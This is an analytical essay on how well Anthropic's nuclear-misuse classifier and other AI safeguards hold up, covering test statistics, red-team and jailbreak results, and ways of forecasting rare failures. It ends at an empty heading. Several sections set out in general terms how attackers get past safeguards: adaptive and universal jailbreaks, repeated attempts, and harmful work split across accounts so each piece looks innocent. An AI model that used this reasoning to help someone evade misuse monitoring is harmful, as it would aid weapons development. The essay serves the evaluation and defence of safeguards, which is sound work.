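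In its full account, Anthropic describes the classifier as a tool for identifying and monitoring, never for blocking. In a shorter announcement, it calls the classifier part of a system "for identifying misuse". The reporters' mistake is understandable, because Anthropic compares the classifier to a spam filter, which keeps messages out of an inbox, and says it works in real time, which blocking would require.

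The best reason to think the nuclear classifier only flagged conversations is that Anthropic had described its biological weapons classifiers differently three months earlier. It said those classifiers restrict what the model can output, and that it exempts some users after vetting them by hand. Anthropic would probably have said so if the nuclear classifier blocked conversations too.

If the classifier only flags, any protection during the conversation comes from Claude's own training to refuse.

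Anthropic described the classifier as an "experimental addition" that was monitoring "a percentage of Claude traffic". The company didn't give the percentage, which Axios called a "limited amount". It is not publicly clear whether the classifier now covers more conversations or has begun to block them. The Fable 5.1 system card lists real-time classifiers among the protections against chemical and biological weapons, but its table of contents has no nuclear heading.

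### What the test results can support

Anthropic reports that the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts, had no false positives, and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. The missing 5.2% were harmful conversations that the classifier labelled benign, which is more dangerous than the opposite error. Axios had to correct its article after describing them as benign conversations labelled harmful.

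The company hasn't published the number of prompts of each kind, but the rates are enough for a reconstruction. If c is the share of concerning prompts, then:

0.948c + (1 − c) = 0.962

c = 0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73

So about 73% of the prompts were concerning. With 300 prompts, that would be about 219 concerning ones, of which the classifier missed about 11, and 81 benign ones. (FedScoop's figure is "more than 300", and 12 misses among 231 concerning prompts, with 85 benign ones, would reproduce all three percentages exactly. The difference is too small to affect what follows.)

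The overall accuracy is the least useful of the three rates because it depends on this mix. A classifier that flagged every prompt would have been 73% accurate in this test. In real traffic, where concerning conversations are rare, a classifier that never flagged anything could be more than 99.9% accurate.

The detection rate is more informative but still uncertain. If the 219 concerning prompts were a random sample of a larger collection, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate across that collection would be roughly 91% to 97%.

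The classifier flagged none of the 81 benign prompts, but a test this small can't rule out a false positive rate of a few percent. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no errors in 81 prompts is (1 − f)⁸¹, which falls to about 5% when f is 3.7%. The statistical "rule of three" gives the same figure: after n trials with no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of benign conversations would have a 44% chance of passing this test without a mistake.

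Anthropic goes too far in saying the result suggests that the system "would not flag" legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. To show with the same confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.1%, it would need to test about 3,000 benign prompts without an error.

These calculations also assume that the prompts were independent, which they probably weren't, because Anthropic generated them from a smaller set of NNSA examples. If every example produced ten variations, and the classifier got either all ten right or all ten wrong, the 219 concerning prompts would count as only about 22 independent ones, and the interval for the detection rate would widen to roughly 77% to 99%. The 81 benign prompts would count as about eight, and the false positive rate could be as high as 31%. The true uncertainty is probably somewhere between this extreme case and full independence.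 Anthropic could narrow that range by publishing the number of original examples.

A larger test of the same kind would make the estimates more precise, but it wouldn't show that the prompts resemble what a real proliferator would write.

### When concerning conversations are rare

Nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were concerning. In real traffic the base rate is far lower. Anthropic hasn't published it, but suppose that among a million nuclear-related conversations, 100 are truly concerning. At the tested detection rate, the classifier would flag about 95 of them and miss about five. The number of false flags depends on a false positive rate that the test measured only loosely:

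| False positive rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 95 | 37,000 | about 1 in 390 |
| 1% | 95 | 10,000 | about 1 in 106 |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | about 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | about half |

All four rates are compatible with no errors in 81 prompts. At a rate of 1%, more than 99% of the flags would be false, but the same classifier would have looked excellent in the test, with about 208 true flags and perhaps one false one.

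Ten thousand false flags would be a more serious problem if the classifier blocked conversations than if it sent them to a reviewer. At five minutes each, reviewing all the flagged conversations would take about 840 hours, or roughly five months of full-time work for one person, which a large AI company can afford. Blocking would interrupt 10,000 innocent conversations to stop 95 harmful ones. Some people would accept that to prevent a nuclear weapon, but the students and engineers affected would soon look for another chatbot. This may be one reason to start by flagging conversations instead of blocking them.

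### What partial coverage does

The classifier can flag only the conversations it processes. If it processes a random tenth of all conversations, it would flag about 9.5% of the concerning ones (0.1 × 0.948), or nine or ten of the 100 in the example.

The classifier should miss at most 5% of terrorists' requests for help with a bomb only if it scanned every conversation and terrorists wrote like the synthetic prompts. *Anthropic scanning Claude chats for DIY nuke queries*, Briefly's digest of an article in The Register, suggests the 5% limit without stating these conditions, perhaps jokingly. Readers could easily draw the same conclusion from the test.

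Partial coverage matters less if the same person has many concerning conversations. Suppose someone has 20, and the classifier checks each with a probability of one in ten. The chance that it flags at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0948)²⁰, or about 86%, provided its misses are independent. But if Anthropic selects a tenth of accounts rather than a tenth of conversations, it never monitors nine out of ten such people, however often they come back. Anthropic hasn't said how it chooses what to monitor.

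A company may also be wrong about where its safeguards are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors gave feedback on its models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off blocking and logging. Anthropic later had Claude search the exchanges, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, nearly all from the company's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

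This gap involved biological classifiers, and there is no public evidence of a similar one in the nuclear classifier. But Anthropic took eleven months to fix the gap even though it treated its biological classifiers as a central protection, and it concluded that other similar problems were more likely than it had thought. The nuclear classifier, an experimental monitor on part of the traffic, probably gets less attention.

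### What happened in real use

Anthropic says the classifier performed well on real conversations, although these were more complex and surprising than the synthetic ones. It gives two examples but no rates.

After events in the Middle East (probably the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025) put nuclear weapons in the news, people discussed them with Claude, and the classifier wrongly flagged some of these conversations as concerning. The true false positive rate is therefore above zero, and it probably rises whenever nuclear weapons are in the news.

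Anthropic corrected these flags by reviewing several flagged conversations together, a method it calls hierarchical summarization. One conversation about a bombed enrichment plant may look suspicious by itself, but fifty in the week of the bombing look like public interest in the news.

This second step could solve much of the base-rate problem. Suppose it clears 99% of the false flags and also, by mistake, 10% of the true ones. The 10,000 false flags in the example would shrink to 100, and the 95 true ones to about 85. Nearly half of the remaining flags would then be genuine, but the whole system's detection rate would fall from 95% to about 85%. Anthropic reports that the summaries correctly cleared harmless conversations. It hasn't reported how often they clear dangerous ones, so the 94.8% detection rate describes only the first step.

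In the other example, the classifier correctly flagged deliberately concerning prompts that Anthropic's own red team sent Claude during routine testing. The red team didn't know about the new classifier. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one respect, because the red team hadn't written its prompts to match the NNSA's list. It also shows that the classifier was running and that someone saw its flags.

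Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts the red team sent or how many the classifier missed. If the classifier flagged ten out of ten, we could be fairly confident that it catches at least 74% of such prompts. If it flagged ten out of fifty, it catches about a fifth of them, and "successfully catching concerning content" would still be true. The red team also made its prompts deliberately concerning and didn't know about the classifier, so it wasn't trying to avoid detection. Someone with a real plan would have good reason to write less obvious prompts.

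TechRadar's *Anthropic will nuke your attempt to use AI to build a nuke* reports Anthropic's claim that the classifier is already catching real-world misuse attempts. Anthropic's account describes only one catch, which was of its own employees.

No later evidence fills this gap. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It covers seven kinds of harm, including biological misuse and the development of conventional weapons, but not nuclear weapons. Perhaps nobody made a serious attempt, which is plausible because few people are in a position to build a nuclear weapon. The classifier may also have missed an attempt, or Anthropic may have passed a case to the government without publishing it. Because the company selected the most notable cases, the absence of a nuclear one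 is slight evidence that it found nothing major, but not evidence that no misuse occurred.

Searching the unflagged conversations would hardly help. In the example, the classifier misses about five concerning conversations among a million, so someone who read 10,000 unflagged conversations at random would have roughly a 5% chance of finding any of the five.

### The critics and Anthropic's reply

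The best-known criticisms of the classifier appeared in Gault's WIRED article *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* (2025). In it, Khlaaf argued that Claude has no nuclear secrets to reveal, and she also objected to the red-teaming behind the classifier. If a model lacked the knowledge to help with a nuclear weapon, she argued, it would give no dangerous answers whatever the NNSA asked, so the absence of such answers wouldn't show that the questions were comprehensive. She therefore thought the results were too inconclusive to build a classifier on.

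Her logic is right. A burglar alarm that stays silent in an empty street hasn't been shown to cover every window. But her objection is stronger against the claim that Claude is safe than against the list of indicators. The NNSA knew a great deal about how countries and terrorists might seek a weapon long before it tested Claude, and it could have written a useful list without asking the model anything. The narrower drawback of red-teaming a weak model is that if it can't answer an early question, the testers never learn what a user would ask next. The list may therefore lack signs that appear only once a conversation has become useful to the user.

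How much this affects the classifier depends on how much of the list came from the red-teaming, and Anthropic says only that the red-teaming informed the list. The synthetic test can't show the size of the effect either, because the NNSA supplied both the indicators and the examples behind the test prompts. If the NNSA overlooked a route to a weapon, it would probably be missing from both, and the classifier could score 100% without being tested on it.

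Stephenson wanted Anthropic to explain its risk model in more detail. A risk model, which AI researchers usually call a threat model, describes who might misuse Claude, for what purpose, with what resources and by what route.

His request is fair and may be the more useful criticism, because the 94.8% is hard to interpret without an answer. If most of the concerning prompts were open questions about weapon design, the classifier may be good at catching a curious amateur who has no chance of getting fissile material. It could still miss the people a model might really help, such as an engineer from a state with a weak technical base who asks why a pump keeps failing, or a group studying how guards protect a nuclear site. Anthropic could answer by reporting a separate detection rate for each kind of actor and each stage of a programme.

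Anthropic could publish a general threat model for nuclear weapons without revealing the specific indicators it looks for, which it has good reason to keep private from attackers. It already publishes such a threat model for chemical and biological weapons. The Fable 5.1 system card describes the concern as a model that significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a first degree in science, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.

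Anthropic replied to WIRED that much of its safety work is building systems for future risks, and that the classifier is an example. This reasonably answers the charge that the classifier is pointless because today's Claude is harmless. The NNSA and Anthropic took more than a year to get from the first tests to a working classifier, so a company that waited until it had a dangerous model would have to release it unprotected or hold it back for about that long.

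The reply doesn't address the other two criticisms. Khlaaf's point about weak models matters more if the aim is to prepare for the future, because the NNSA developed the indicators by questioning models from 2024 and early 2025. Those models mostly answered questions, whereas most of the attackers in the cyber operations that Anthropic disrupted in 2026 had AI systems carry out much of the work. Someone who used Claude that way for a nuclear programme might give it a few unremarkable instructions and let it run simulations for hours. A classifier built and tested on the kind of thing people typed in 2025 might not flag those instructions, and Anthropic has published no test of whether it would recognise the simulation work.

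## Why can a safeguard pass red-team tests and still fail against real misuse?

A red-team test shows how a safeguard performed against particular testers and methods over a limited time. Someone who wants help with a weapon may keep trying for longer, change approach after every refusal and divide the work into pieces that look harmless. Testers have some advantages of their own, because they often get inside information and don't risk losing their accounts. A safeguard can therefore do better or worse against real misuse than it did in a test.

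Anthropic has published no results from people trying to get past its nuclear classifier. The best public evidence comes from safeguards against biological, chemical and cyber misuse.

### Fixed prompts and attackers who adapt

A developer can easily test a safeguard by running a fixed list of prompts through it, but a real attacker who is refused tries something else. A jailbreak is an input that gets past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on all or most of the forbidden questions on a subject, so an attacker who finds one can use it for a whole project.

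The result of a fixed test depends heavily on which model the prompts target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test using prompts that AI systems wrote to get past OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI gave these prompts to several models without their usual classifiers. On the high-risk biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused to help 5.8% of the time and its successor, Astra, 97.3% of the time. OpenAI says the older model's low score is expected because the prompts targeted models like it. By the same reasoning, Astra's score would probably fall if attackers wrote prompts to target Astra.

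OpenAI also tested its models against automated attackers that adjust their strategy after each reply. A model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of a set number of attempts. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, which is stronger evidence of improvement than the 97.3% figure.

In early 2025, Anthropic tested its Constitutional Classifiers in two ways. These classifiers are trained on examples that a model generates from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 86% of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts worked on Claude without the classifiers and 4.4% worked with them. The company then gave the public a week to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the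 first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Nobody could have predicted this from the 4.4%, which is an average over many prompts. The public challenge tested whether anyone could find a single approach that worked every time. The nuclear classifier's published result has the same limitation because it is also an average over synthetic prompts.

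### How long the testers keep trying

Before the public challenge, Anthropic had offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak against an earlier prototype. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody found one. This doesn't establish that the prototype was stronger than the system in the public challenge, though it may have been, since it also refused too many harmless questions. If testers found universal jailbreaks at the public challenge's rate of one per 3,700 hours, they would still have a 44% chance of finding none in 3,000 hours. By the rule of three, finding none is compatible with a true rate as high as one per 1,000 hours.

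These numbers are not large for a determined attacker. Ten people working full time would put in 3,700 hours in a little over nine weeks, and a government could easily afford to pay them.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic has since improved the system. Paid testers attacked four versions, using eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a serious failure whenever one attack got answers to more than five questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. They called an attack universal if it did this for all eight.

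| Version | Attempts | Serious failures | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version, and the one serious failure took 30 hours to find. In a month-long trial on ordinary traffic, that version flagged only 0.05% of requests as ones to refuse, so it did not get this result by refusing everything.

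This is good evidence that the final version is hard to beat, but weaker evidence that it is better than the others, because the testers made fewer attempts on it. At the previous generation's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious failures on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The versions also guarded different Claude models, which makes them harder to compare.

Testers in the paid programme found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version in more than half a million attempts. Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

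OpenAI had a similar experience with Astra. Four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop cyber attacks, and the company then added countermeasures. One part of those searches used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a single A100, a common AI chip, counting only the computing done by the model under attack. Few outside testers have that much computing power, though some governments do.

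The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares the effort needed to jailbreak two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system and more than seven hours in the later one, roughly a fortyfold increase. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer. But seven hours is only one working day for an expert, and the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

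### What a 5.2% miss rate means for someone who tries again

In Anthropic's published test, the nuclear classifier missed 5.2% of the concerning prompts. Suppose real attempts resemble those prompts, and each has an independent 5.2% chance of going unflagged. The chance that at least one of n attempts goes unflagged is:

1 − 0.948ⁿ

If a classifier catches nearly 95% of attempts, an attacker has an even chance of getting at least one past it in 13 attempts, and about a 90% chance in 44. The attacker may therefore get something through in a single afternoon.

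However, one unflagged exchange may not help an attacker much. OpenAI assumes in its threat model for biological weapons that an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help over several steps. If a project needs three undetected exchanges in a row, and each has a 5.2% chance of going undetected, its chance of success on one run is 0.052³, or about 0.014%.

The company's response to a flag matters as much as the miss rate. If every flag closes the account and forces the attacker to start again, the attacker would need about 7,100 accounts on average to complete the three exchanges. If nobody acts on the flags and any three unflagged exchanges will do, the attacker would need an average of 3/0.052, or about 58 attempts, with the same classifier accuracy.

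Real misses are correlated, which can help either the attacker or the defender. Suppose the classifier always misses 5.2% of projects, perhaps because they involve a route to a weapon that is missing from the NNSA's list, and always catches the rest. An attacker whose project falls in this blind spot can complete any number of exchanges without being flagged. The chance of completing a three-exchange project undetected is then 5.2% instead of 0.014%, about 370 times higher. Attackers outside the blind spot gain nothing by trying again, but they can search for it, and a universal jailbreak is a blind spot that someone has found this way.

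Dependence between attempts favours the defender when one flag affects all later attempts. If the first flag closes the account, about 95% of attackers never make a second attempt from it. Even without closures, someone who makes 13 attempts to get an even chance of one miss will set off about 12 flags on average, and a reviewer who reads any of them may stop the whole project. This protection disappears if nobody reads the flags or if the classifier doesn't monitor the account.

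### Work that looks innocent in pieces

The calculation also assumes that every step of a harmful project looks concerning to a reader, but often a step won't. In its threat model for cyber attacks, OpenAI recognises that a user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools into something harmful.

Suppose five engineers in a secret programme each use a separate account to ask about an ordinary problem at an industrial plant. A classifier could reasonably label all five conversations benign, and the programme would still get help. A test that scores one conversation at a time can't detect this failure, because it would count each label as correct.

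Developers have begun to look beyond single conversations. OpenAI says in an account of its preparations for Astra that it improved its safeguards' ability to use context from several conversations. Anthropic's summaries of related nuclear conversations have a similar purpose, but they cover only conversations the classifier has already flagged. Neither company can easily see what its users ask a competitor's model.

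Even models from the same company can differ in how often they refuse harmful requests. On a fixed set of high-risk biology prompts, Astra refused 97.3% of the time, while two cheaper models in the same family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, refused 85.8% and 73.8%. These figures exclude the classifiers that protect the models in normal use. But a person with many questions doesn't have to put them all to the best-defended model, and a good result for that model doesn't show how well the others are defended.

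### Cases that nobody imagined

People who design a red-team test can include only the kinds of misuse they think of. Anthropic could correct the false flags that followed nuclear news because the flags had drawn its attention to those conversations. If the classifier misses a dangerous conversation that nobody anticipated, the developer would normally not notice it, so developers learn much more about a classifier's false alarms than about its misses.

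A developer that writes both the rules and the test may also fail to notice that its rules are too narrow. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe biological requests and 97% of those with both harmful and harmless uses. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, used its own set of requests to test a version with safeguards. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse and answered 95.3% of the benign ones. The scores are not directly comparable, because SecureBio may want a stricter limit. But a customer who saw only OpenAI's figures would not know that specialists disagreed with the company about what to refuse. No outside group has published a similar test of the nuclear classifier.

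Actual misuse can also involve different tasks from those tested. In the cyber operations that Anthropic disrupted in 2026, most attackers had AI systems carry out much of the work, whereas participants in the company's public challenge were trying to get written answers to eight set questions.

### After the test

A test result applies to the system as it was when it was tested, and AI products change quickly. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. By the end of the month, it had added GPT-6 Sol and Luna, as well as dots, which are always-on agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves). Dots run mainly on Astra. A safeguard that works well on short chats may do worse on an agent that works for hours.

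Newer models are not automatically better protected. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Differences in ability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance. The institute concludes that protection depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into it, and that a more capable model may even be easier to attack if the developer doesn't improve its defences too.

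A safeguard can also be missing from part of a product. Red-teaming the public version of Claude would not have revealed that Anthropic's biological classifiers were switched off for its contractors for eleven months.

Finding a weakness makes people safer only once the developer fixes it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how US and UK government testers attacked successive versions of the company's classifiers over a year and found weaknesses both before and after release. Anthropic could patch some of them directly, but one universal jailbreak exposed a more basic problem, and the company restructured the safeguard to deal with it.

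From this work, Anthropic concluded that a single evaluation is useful, but testers find more complex flaws as they keep working on a system and get to know it well. It also found that public bounties complement specialist teams, because bounties produce many varied reports and specialists find subtle problems. The UK AI Security Institute reports that its red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities in biosecurity alone. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many the companies fixed and how quickly.

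A new model can reintroduce weaknesses that developers had fixed, so it is worth rerunning known jailbreaks on it. OpenAI did this with Astra and found no material deterioration. But these tests can't reveal weaknesses that nobody has found yet.

The nuclear classifier may take longer to fix than most. If it misses a conversation because its list lacks a warning sign, Anthropic needs the NNSA to supply that sign in a form the agency can legally share. It is not publicly clear whether the two are still working together.

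### What real attackers lack

Most published tests give the attacker some advantages. Anthropic gave government testers versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully guarded, along with documents on how the safeguards worked, lists of known weaknesses and live classifier scores. An ordinary user sees only whether an answer arrives, and can't tell when a classifier flags a conversation without blocking it. An equally skilled outsider would therefore probably need longer than a government tester to find the same weakness.

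This advantage lasts only while the weakness stays secret. The attack that took the UK institute's experts 10 minutes used a publicly known vulnerability. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, others can use it without the skill or time needed to discover it.

Real attackers also face consequences that testers don't. Participants in Anthropic's public challenge had more than 300,000 chats with the model, and the company left the classifiers unchanged all week. Anthropic notes that in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly set off the classifiers and update the classifiers when it discovered a weakness. OpenAI reviews accounts that cross certain risk thresholds and may restrict, suspend or ban them. Someone planning a nuclear weapon also runs the risk that the company could tell the police. A lone individual has more to fear from bans and police reports than someone working for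 a government, which can give its staff new identities and is unlikely to arrest them.

Attackers also lack a reliable way to tell whether an answer is right. In the public challenge, an automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough to count. Someone trying to build a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked, which is much slower.

Some jailbreaks also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of graduate-level science questions. It normally got 74.2% right, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. As a rough illustration, if a plan required five such answers to all be right, the chance of that would fall from about 22% to 3% under the first attack and to less than 0.4% under the second.

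Developers can't count on jailbreaks making a model's answers worse, though. Cunningham and colleagues take the difference between the two attacks as a sign that attackers can probably find others that degrade the answers less. The UK AI Security Institute reports that its own universal jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The institute also cautions that a model's willingness to answer doesn't show that the answer is correct, or that a novice could use it.

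### How far the evidence carries over to nuclear requests

Skilled people with enough time have found ways past AI safeguards in every subject where researchers have published serious attempts. The same is probably true of safeguards against nuclear misuse, since there is no obvious reason they would be an exception.

The amount of effort needed to find a jailbreak carries over less well to nuclear safeguards. The seven-hour result comes from biological misuse, which is among the most heavily defended subjects, and the UK AI Security Institute often found jailbreaks much more easily on other subjects. A nuclear safeguard that has received less work would probably fail sooner. The tests by Cunningham and colleagues covered nuclear weapons along with other subjects, but the totals don't show how well the classifiers did on nuclear questions.

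The institute also suggests that a subject with few harmless uses may be easier to defend. Weapon design fits that description fairly well, so biology may be a reasonable guide to questions about it. But people ask about running an industrial plant or protecting a nuclear site for legitimate reasons every day. Cyber security is a better guide to those questions, because attackers and defenders often need the same help. On OpenAI's fixed prompts, Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber requests and 97% to 98% of the biological ones. The prompts differed, so this is only a hint that requests like the cyber ones are harder to defend against.

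Evidence from cyber misuse probably overstates how much a nuclear attacker would gain from a single harmful answer that a safeguard fails to block. A hacker can run a program, often find out quickly whether it works, and go back to the model with the error. Someone working on a nuclear weapon may wait months to learn that an answer was wrong. But testers without classified information have much the same difficulty telling whether an answer is right.

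Cyber attacks are common enough for defenders to learn from real cases. Serious nuclear attempts are probably very rare, so a blind spot in a nuclear safeguard could last for years without anyone at the company noticing.

The defender's advantages may be smallest against a state with a weak technical base, the kind of actor a model could plausibly help most. Such a state can replace the accounts it loses and pay people to keep trying to get past the safeguard. It may also have a plant where its engineers can test the model's answers.

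## What testing would show that a safeguard is reliable?

Eight kinds of test together could show that a safeguard stops a stated kind of attacker who puts in up to a stated amount of effort. No single test could show this, and even all eight couldn't show that nobody will ever get past the safeguard. Developers already do several of these tests for biological and cyber misuse, but the public evidence on the nuclear classifier covers only parts of two of them.

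The nearest thing to an official guide is the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025. It asks a developer to take five steps:

- State what the safeguards must prevent, who might attempt it and what the developer is assuming.
- List the safeguards, including those that control who gets access and those that keep the others effective over time.
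- Gather evidence that they work, and have outsiders collect or check some of it.
- Plan regular retests.
- Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and share the reasoning with outside critics.

This procedure does not specify what result a safeguard must achieve to pass. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the remaining problem as choosing what to measure and which result would be good enough for a given level of risk.

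### How much risk is acceptable?

The testing programme starts with a threat model and a limit on how much uplift may remain with the safeguards on. Without that limit, nobody can say whether stopping 95% of dangerous projects is enough.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues for basing such limits on expected harm, roughly the number of attempts times the chance that each succeeds times the damage a success would do. Suppose five groups a year ask a model for help with a nuclear weapon and, without safeguards, the model raises each group's chance of success by one in a thousand. The model adds 0.005 successes a year, or one every 200 years. If the government will tolerate one every 2,000 years, the safeguards have to stop nine in ten attempts. If experts have underestimated the increase in each group's chance of success by a factor of ten, the safeguards have to stop 99 in 100.

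These inputs are guesses. When *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applied its method to biological weapons, the evidence was too limited to support a numerical limit, and there is even less evidence about nuclear attempts. Writing the guesses down lets critics dispute a particular number and determines how large the later tests need to be, though it proves nothing about the safeguard.

### What can the model do without its safeguards?

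The next step is to test the model with its safeguards off, because a model that refuses to give dangerous help may still be capable of giving it. The result determines what the developer has to show in its safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case. An inability case argues that the model can't give dangerous help. If it can, the developer has to argue that the safeguards prevent people from getting that help.

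Ideally, this test would measure uplift for each kind of actor in the threat model. If the test would probably have detected any uplift but found none, the developer could stop testing until it had a more capable model.

The unguarded answers also help with scoring. Anthropic reports that versions of Claude without safeguards let government testers score harmful answers more precisely. With more precise scoring, an evasive answer that leaves out everything useful doesn't count as a failure of the safeguard.

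### How many prompts are enough?

The developer can test the safeguard on new prompts written by people with security clearances who had no part in building it. The NNSA supplied both the warning signs and the examples for Anthropic's test, so new writers might think of a route to a weapon that the agency overlooked.

SecureBio runs private biology tests in a way that would suit this step. It withholds the solutions from developers, forbids them to train on the tests, and reports only overall scores so that they can't tune a model to particular tasks. But overall scores can hide weaknesses. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends separate results for each category of risk, along with the false positive rate on benign prompts. For nuclear weapons, the government would have to decide how much detail it could release without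 revealing which questions matter most.

If a safeguard misses nothing in n independent tests, the highest miss rate m still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05. The table gives the number of tests needed to rule out miss rates above m at this confidence level if the safeguard misses nothing, and the larger number needed if it may miss once.

| To support a miss rate below | Tests with no misses | Tests with one miss |
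|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

About 300 tests without a miss support a miss rate below 1%, and about 3,000 support a rate below 0.1%. These are minimums, and a good safeguard can easily fail a test of the minimum size. A classifier that misses 0.5% of prompts has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 without a miss. After a failure, the developer may try again with a new set, which gives a worse classifier more chances to pass by luck. One that misses exactly 1% of prompts has a 5% chance of passing each time and a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten tries, so the developer should report every attempt.

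The prompts also have to be independent. If testers write k variations of each idea, and the results for variations of the same idea have a correlation of r, then n prompts are equivalent to only about n / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones. With ten variations and a correlation of 0.3, 3,000 prompts are equivalent to about 810 independent ones, enough to support a claim that the miss rate is below 0.4%, but not that it is below 0.1%.

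Covering the whole threat model takes even more work, because four kinds of actor and five stages of a weapons programme make 20 combinations. Supporting a claim that the miss rate is below 1% in each combination would take nearly 6,000 prompts in total. An expert who wrote five good prompts a day would need more than five years. For a 5% limit, the same expert would need about a year, which is realistic for a government laboratory.

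### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A model's answers vary, so a prompt that fails once may succeed on a later try. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. One of them, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when the researchers took only its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

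Asking every question 10,000 times is impractical, so researchers are developing ways to estimate rare failures from fewer samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the chance that each test prompt will produce a harmful answer, then extrapolates from the most dangerous prompts. The paper found that the logarithm of the highest chance tends to shrink toward zero by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

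For example, suppose the most dangerous prompt in a typical hundred has a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of producing a harmful answer, and the most dangerous in a thousand has a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in prompts, the most dangerous prompt in 10,000 will have a chance of about one in 460, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about one in 60. A developer could therefore predict a serious problem even if the test produced no harmful answers.

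Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried this on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough for an early warning, but not for certifying that a risk is below a precise limit. They mostly measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which is easier to compute than the chance that it would give any useful answer.

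Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard method for estimating rare events. They alter the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If 10% of the altered model's answers are harmful, and the original was on average a thousandth as likely to give those answers, the original's estimated rate of harmful answers is 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model directly. It requires access to the model's internal workings, so an outsider couldn't use it on a closed model without the developer's help.

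*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does not alter the model. It periodically checks partly written answers and allocates more of the sampling budget to those that seem to be heading towards a harmful result. Developers also need a fair way to compare such methods. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates and still works when a method wrongly puts the chance at zero.

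All these forecasts depend on the test prompts resembling the ones people will use. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test prompts from past use, but for nuclear weapons there may be almost no genuine attempts to draw from. Jones and colleagues also assume that attackers don't adjust their prompts in response to the model.

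### Measuring an attacker's effort

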